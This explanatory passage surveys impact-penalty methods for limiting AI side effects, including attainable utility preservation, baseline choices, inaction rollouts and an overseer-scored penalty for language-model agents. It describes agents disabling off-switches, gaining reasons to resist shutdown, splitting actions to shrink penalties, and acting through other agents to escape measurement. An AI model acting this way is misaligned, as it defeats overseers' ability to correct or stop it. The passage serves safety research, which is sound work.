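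For each combination, the researchers tried eight values of the weight β and kept the one that led to the best behavior by a measure hidden from the agent. The failures are convincing because none of the eight values prevented them. The successes are weaker evidence, because a designer who doesn't know what the side effects will be can't tune β this way. The penalties caused the bad behavior, since without any penalty the agent scored 98% of the maximum on the vase task and 80% on the sushi task.

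### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced both the last-action baseline and the attainable-utility measure. Their designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards that have nothing to do with the task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the agent could earn from then on under the i-th auxiliary reward if it takes action a now, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

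PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

total reward = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Suppose two auxiliary rewards are worth 10 and 30 if the agent does nothing, and 12 and 20 if it acts. The penalty is 2 + 10 = 12 and the scale is 10 + 30 = 40, so the agent loses (12/40)λ = 0.3λ.

The auxiliary rewards can be random. In small grid worlds, five random rewards were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner, because a stuck crate makes many goals harder to achieve. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) then used a single auxiliary reward in SafeLife, a much larger game in which small disturbances can spread.

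The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses so that the agent has a reason not to disable its off-switch. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, disabling the switch increases what it can achieve, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. Turner and colleagues tested this by changing one part of their method at a time. The full method passed all five tests. When the penalty counted only losses, the agent disabled the off-switch. With the never-acted baseline, it failed only the vase test. With the starting-state baseline, it disabled the switch and also interfered with a moving pallet.

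### Effects that come later

The simplest form of the last-action baseline misses most delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. When it later hits the ground, it breaks whether or not the agent skips its latest action, so the agent gets no penalty for the breakage.

The off-switch test shows how large the error can be. The agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch in one of the first two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. If the agent disables the switch in the first step, the discounted total of this reward is 1 / (1 − 0.996) = 250. If it does nothing in the first step, it can still get 249 by disabling the switch in the second. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of 1, even though the agent would be shut down if it never disabled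 the switch.

The fix is to simulate doing nothing for several more steps, once from the state after the action and once from the baseline, and compare the results. Researchers call these simulations *inaction rollouts*. In the off-switch test, the agent is still on in only one simulation, so the penalty is large. In the other example, the vase breaks in only one simulation. Turner and colleagues compare the two simulations at a single later time, while Krakovna and colleagues take a discounted average over all later times.

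Rollouts require a model of the world, and they work badly when doing nothing is dangerous. On a winding road, a car will crash if its driver does nothing. Spilling coffee in the car doesn't matter compared with a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for it. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) add that a rollout assumes the agent won't finish what it started. If the agent jumps, for example, the rollout assumes it will do nothing to land safely.

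### The open door

Even with rollouts, the last-action baseline gives an agent no reason to prevent harm that it has already set in motion. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent must open the front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house.

Suppose the trip is worth 10 points, a broken vase subtracts 4, and the effort of closing the door subtracts 1. With the last-action baseline, the agent loses the 4 points as soon as it opens the door, because the rollout predicts that the vase will break. Closing the door doesn't restore those points, so it only lowers the agent's total from 6 to 5. With the never-acted baseline, the agent loses the 4 points only if the vase actually breaks, so closing the door raises its total from 6 to 9.

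*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives a more serious version. An agent driving a car accelerates on a straight road, and the car will keep its speed if the agent then does nothing. Further along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The agent receives the penalty for hitting the pedestrian when it accelerates, whether or not it later stops. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the agent would probably receive a further penalty for braking.

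Closing the door and braking are both offsetting, since the agent undoes the effects of its own earlier action. The vase on the belt is different because saving it was the purpose of the task, while opening the door was only a means to an end. None of the three baselines distinguishes between purposes and means.

### Should agents be allowed to undo their actions?

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues recommended the never-acted baseline, which allows all offsetting, and proposed using the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. The agent would receive a reward at every step while the vase is intact, instead of a single reward of 50 for the rescue. If it receives 3 per step and the penalty is 2, it gains by keeping the vase safe.

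Lindner and colleagues give three objections:

- A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to make the agent accept other side effects.
- Many tasks have no clear point at which they are complete.
- An agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off.

The first objection seems the easiest to answer. Its force depends on how far the reward exceeds the penalty for the task's own effects, which is 1 per step in this example. A designer could keep that margin small, but would have to know the penalty fairly well. The shutdown objection is harder, because the continuing reward is what prevents the offsetting.

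Lindner and colleagues conclude that the problem needs a new baseline. They suggest using a causal model of the task to let the agent undo everything except what follows from reaching the goal. This would protect the rescued vase and still let the agent close the door. However, it requires a causal model, and they leave open how to extend it to tasks without a distinct goal.

Krakovna's post suggests a simpler compromise, restarting the never-acted baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns a task reward. In the conveyor-belt example, the baseline restarts with the vase off the belt, so the agent has no reason to put it back. In the door example, the agent earns nothing until it reaches the store, so the baseline is still the house with its door closed. This handles both cases correctly, but only if rewards are rare and come at the right time. If a designer added a small reward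 for getting through the door, the baseline would restart with the door open.

The right answer may also depend on how much time has passed. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) argues that offsetting is often good in the short term but can do severe harm later, because other people may have made plans that depend on the change. If a robot builds a footbridge and people come to rely on it, removing the bridge years later would not restore the original situation. The paper discusses the option of comparing a plan for a limited period with doing nothing over the same period. As with rate limits, this creates a boundary, and the agent is not penalized for effects that appear after the period ends.

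They also describe a penalty that charges the agent only for the change in its distance from the baseline:

γ × d(next state; its baseline) − d(current state; its baseline)

These terms telescope, like the potentials used in reward shaping, so their total depends only on the final state. If the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, an agent that keeps the vase safe would lose about 2 instead of 36. But it could still avoid that loss by letting the vase break before the end, so the penalty allows both good and bad offsetting.

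There is little experimental evidence on this dispute. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues found that a method with the never-acted baseline avoided both interference and side effects in small grid worlds, but they did not design those tests to show whether agents would offset. The cases for and against their proposed task reward rest on examples and argument.

### Small steps and other agents

A penalty that resets at each step can also miss harm that builds up gradually. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each tree it cuts down and loses 0.5 for the change to the forest. With the last-action baseline, the two states being compared always differ by one tree, so the robot gains 0.5 per tree and cuts down the entire forest. With the never-acted baseline, the designer could make the penalty proportional to the square of the number of missing trees. The hundredth tree would then add 199 times as much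 to the penalty as the first.

Dividing by SCALE creates a related problem in the attainable-utility penalty. If an agent increases all its attainable utilities tenfold in one step, the ratio of PENALTY to SCALE is 9. If it does so in many small steps, each increase is divided by a scale that has already grown, and the ratios add up to only about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. The agent can therefore reduce its total penalty by splitting up the increase. For losses, small steps lead to a larger total penalty.

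An agent can also cause harm through somebody else. The attainable-utility penalty measures what the agent itself could achieve, so if the agent builds a second machine that it doesn't control, or persuades a person to act for it, their abilities don't count as its own. Naiff and Goel explain that an agent can use this gap to defeat a penalty on gaining abilities but not one on losing them. A penalty based on features of the world, such as air pressure in a city or the price of a stock, doesn't have this gap because it counts changes to those features no matter who caused them, but somebody has to choose the features.

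### Recent versions

Researchers still use the last-action baseline despite these problems. Tong, Lu and colleagues chose it in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) because it doesn't penalize one action repeatedly and because doing nothing always has a penalty of zero. Their experiments show a drawback of the second property. An agent has to reach a goal in a small grid world where a person is trapped in a vat, and it can free the person by smashing the vat.

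In one layout, the vat blocked the shortest path. An agent with no impact penalty smashed it on the way and freed the person in 98.7% of episodes. With the penalty, the agent left the vat intact and freed the person in 0.3% of episodes. When the researchers added a reward for improving the person's situation, the agent freed the person in 99.8%. An impact penalty discourages the agent from causing harm, but gives it no reason to prevent harm that would happen anyway.

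Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents. Several smaller models, the overseers, score each possible action and a cautious baseline action a₀. If qᵢ is the score from overseer i, the penalty is

λ × Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

The comparison starts over at each step, but the weight λ depends on past violations. It rises after a violation and falls after a step without one, much like a Lagrange multiplier. With a target rate of 10% and the paper's step size of 0.1, a violation adds 0.09 and a step without one subtracts 0.01, so nine steps without a violation cancel one violation.

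Overman and Bayati tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the actions, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 served as overseers. The table shows averages over ten runs of 100 steps in one game:

| Rule | Violation rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
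| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target greatly reduced violations with no visible loss of reward, but under the strictest one the agent got little more reward than it would have by always choosing the baseline action. The zero in the last row is there by definition, because the baseline was whichever action had the fewest violations, and only avoidable violations counted.

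The method controls only the long-run rate of violations, so steps without violations can offset steps with them. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that this makes it less suitable for rare catastrophes, where no number of clean steps could make up for one violation. Their guarantee also assumes that the baseline action is always harmless, which is false for a car on a winding road.
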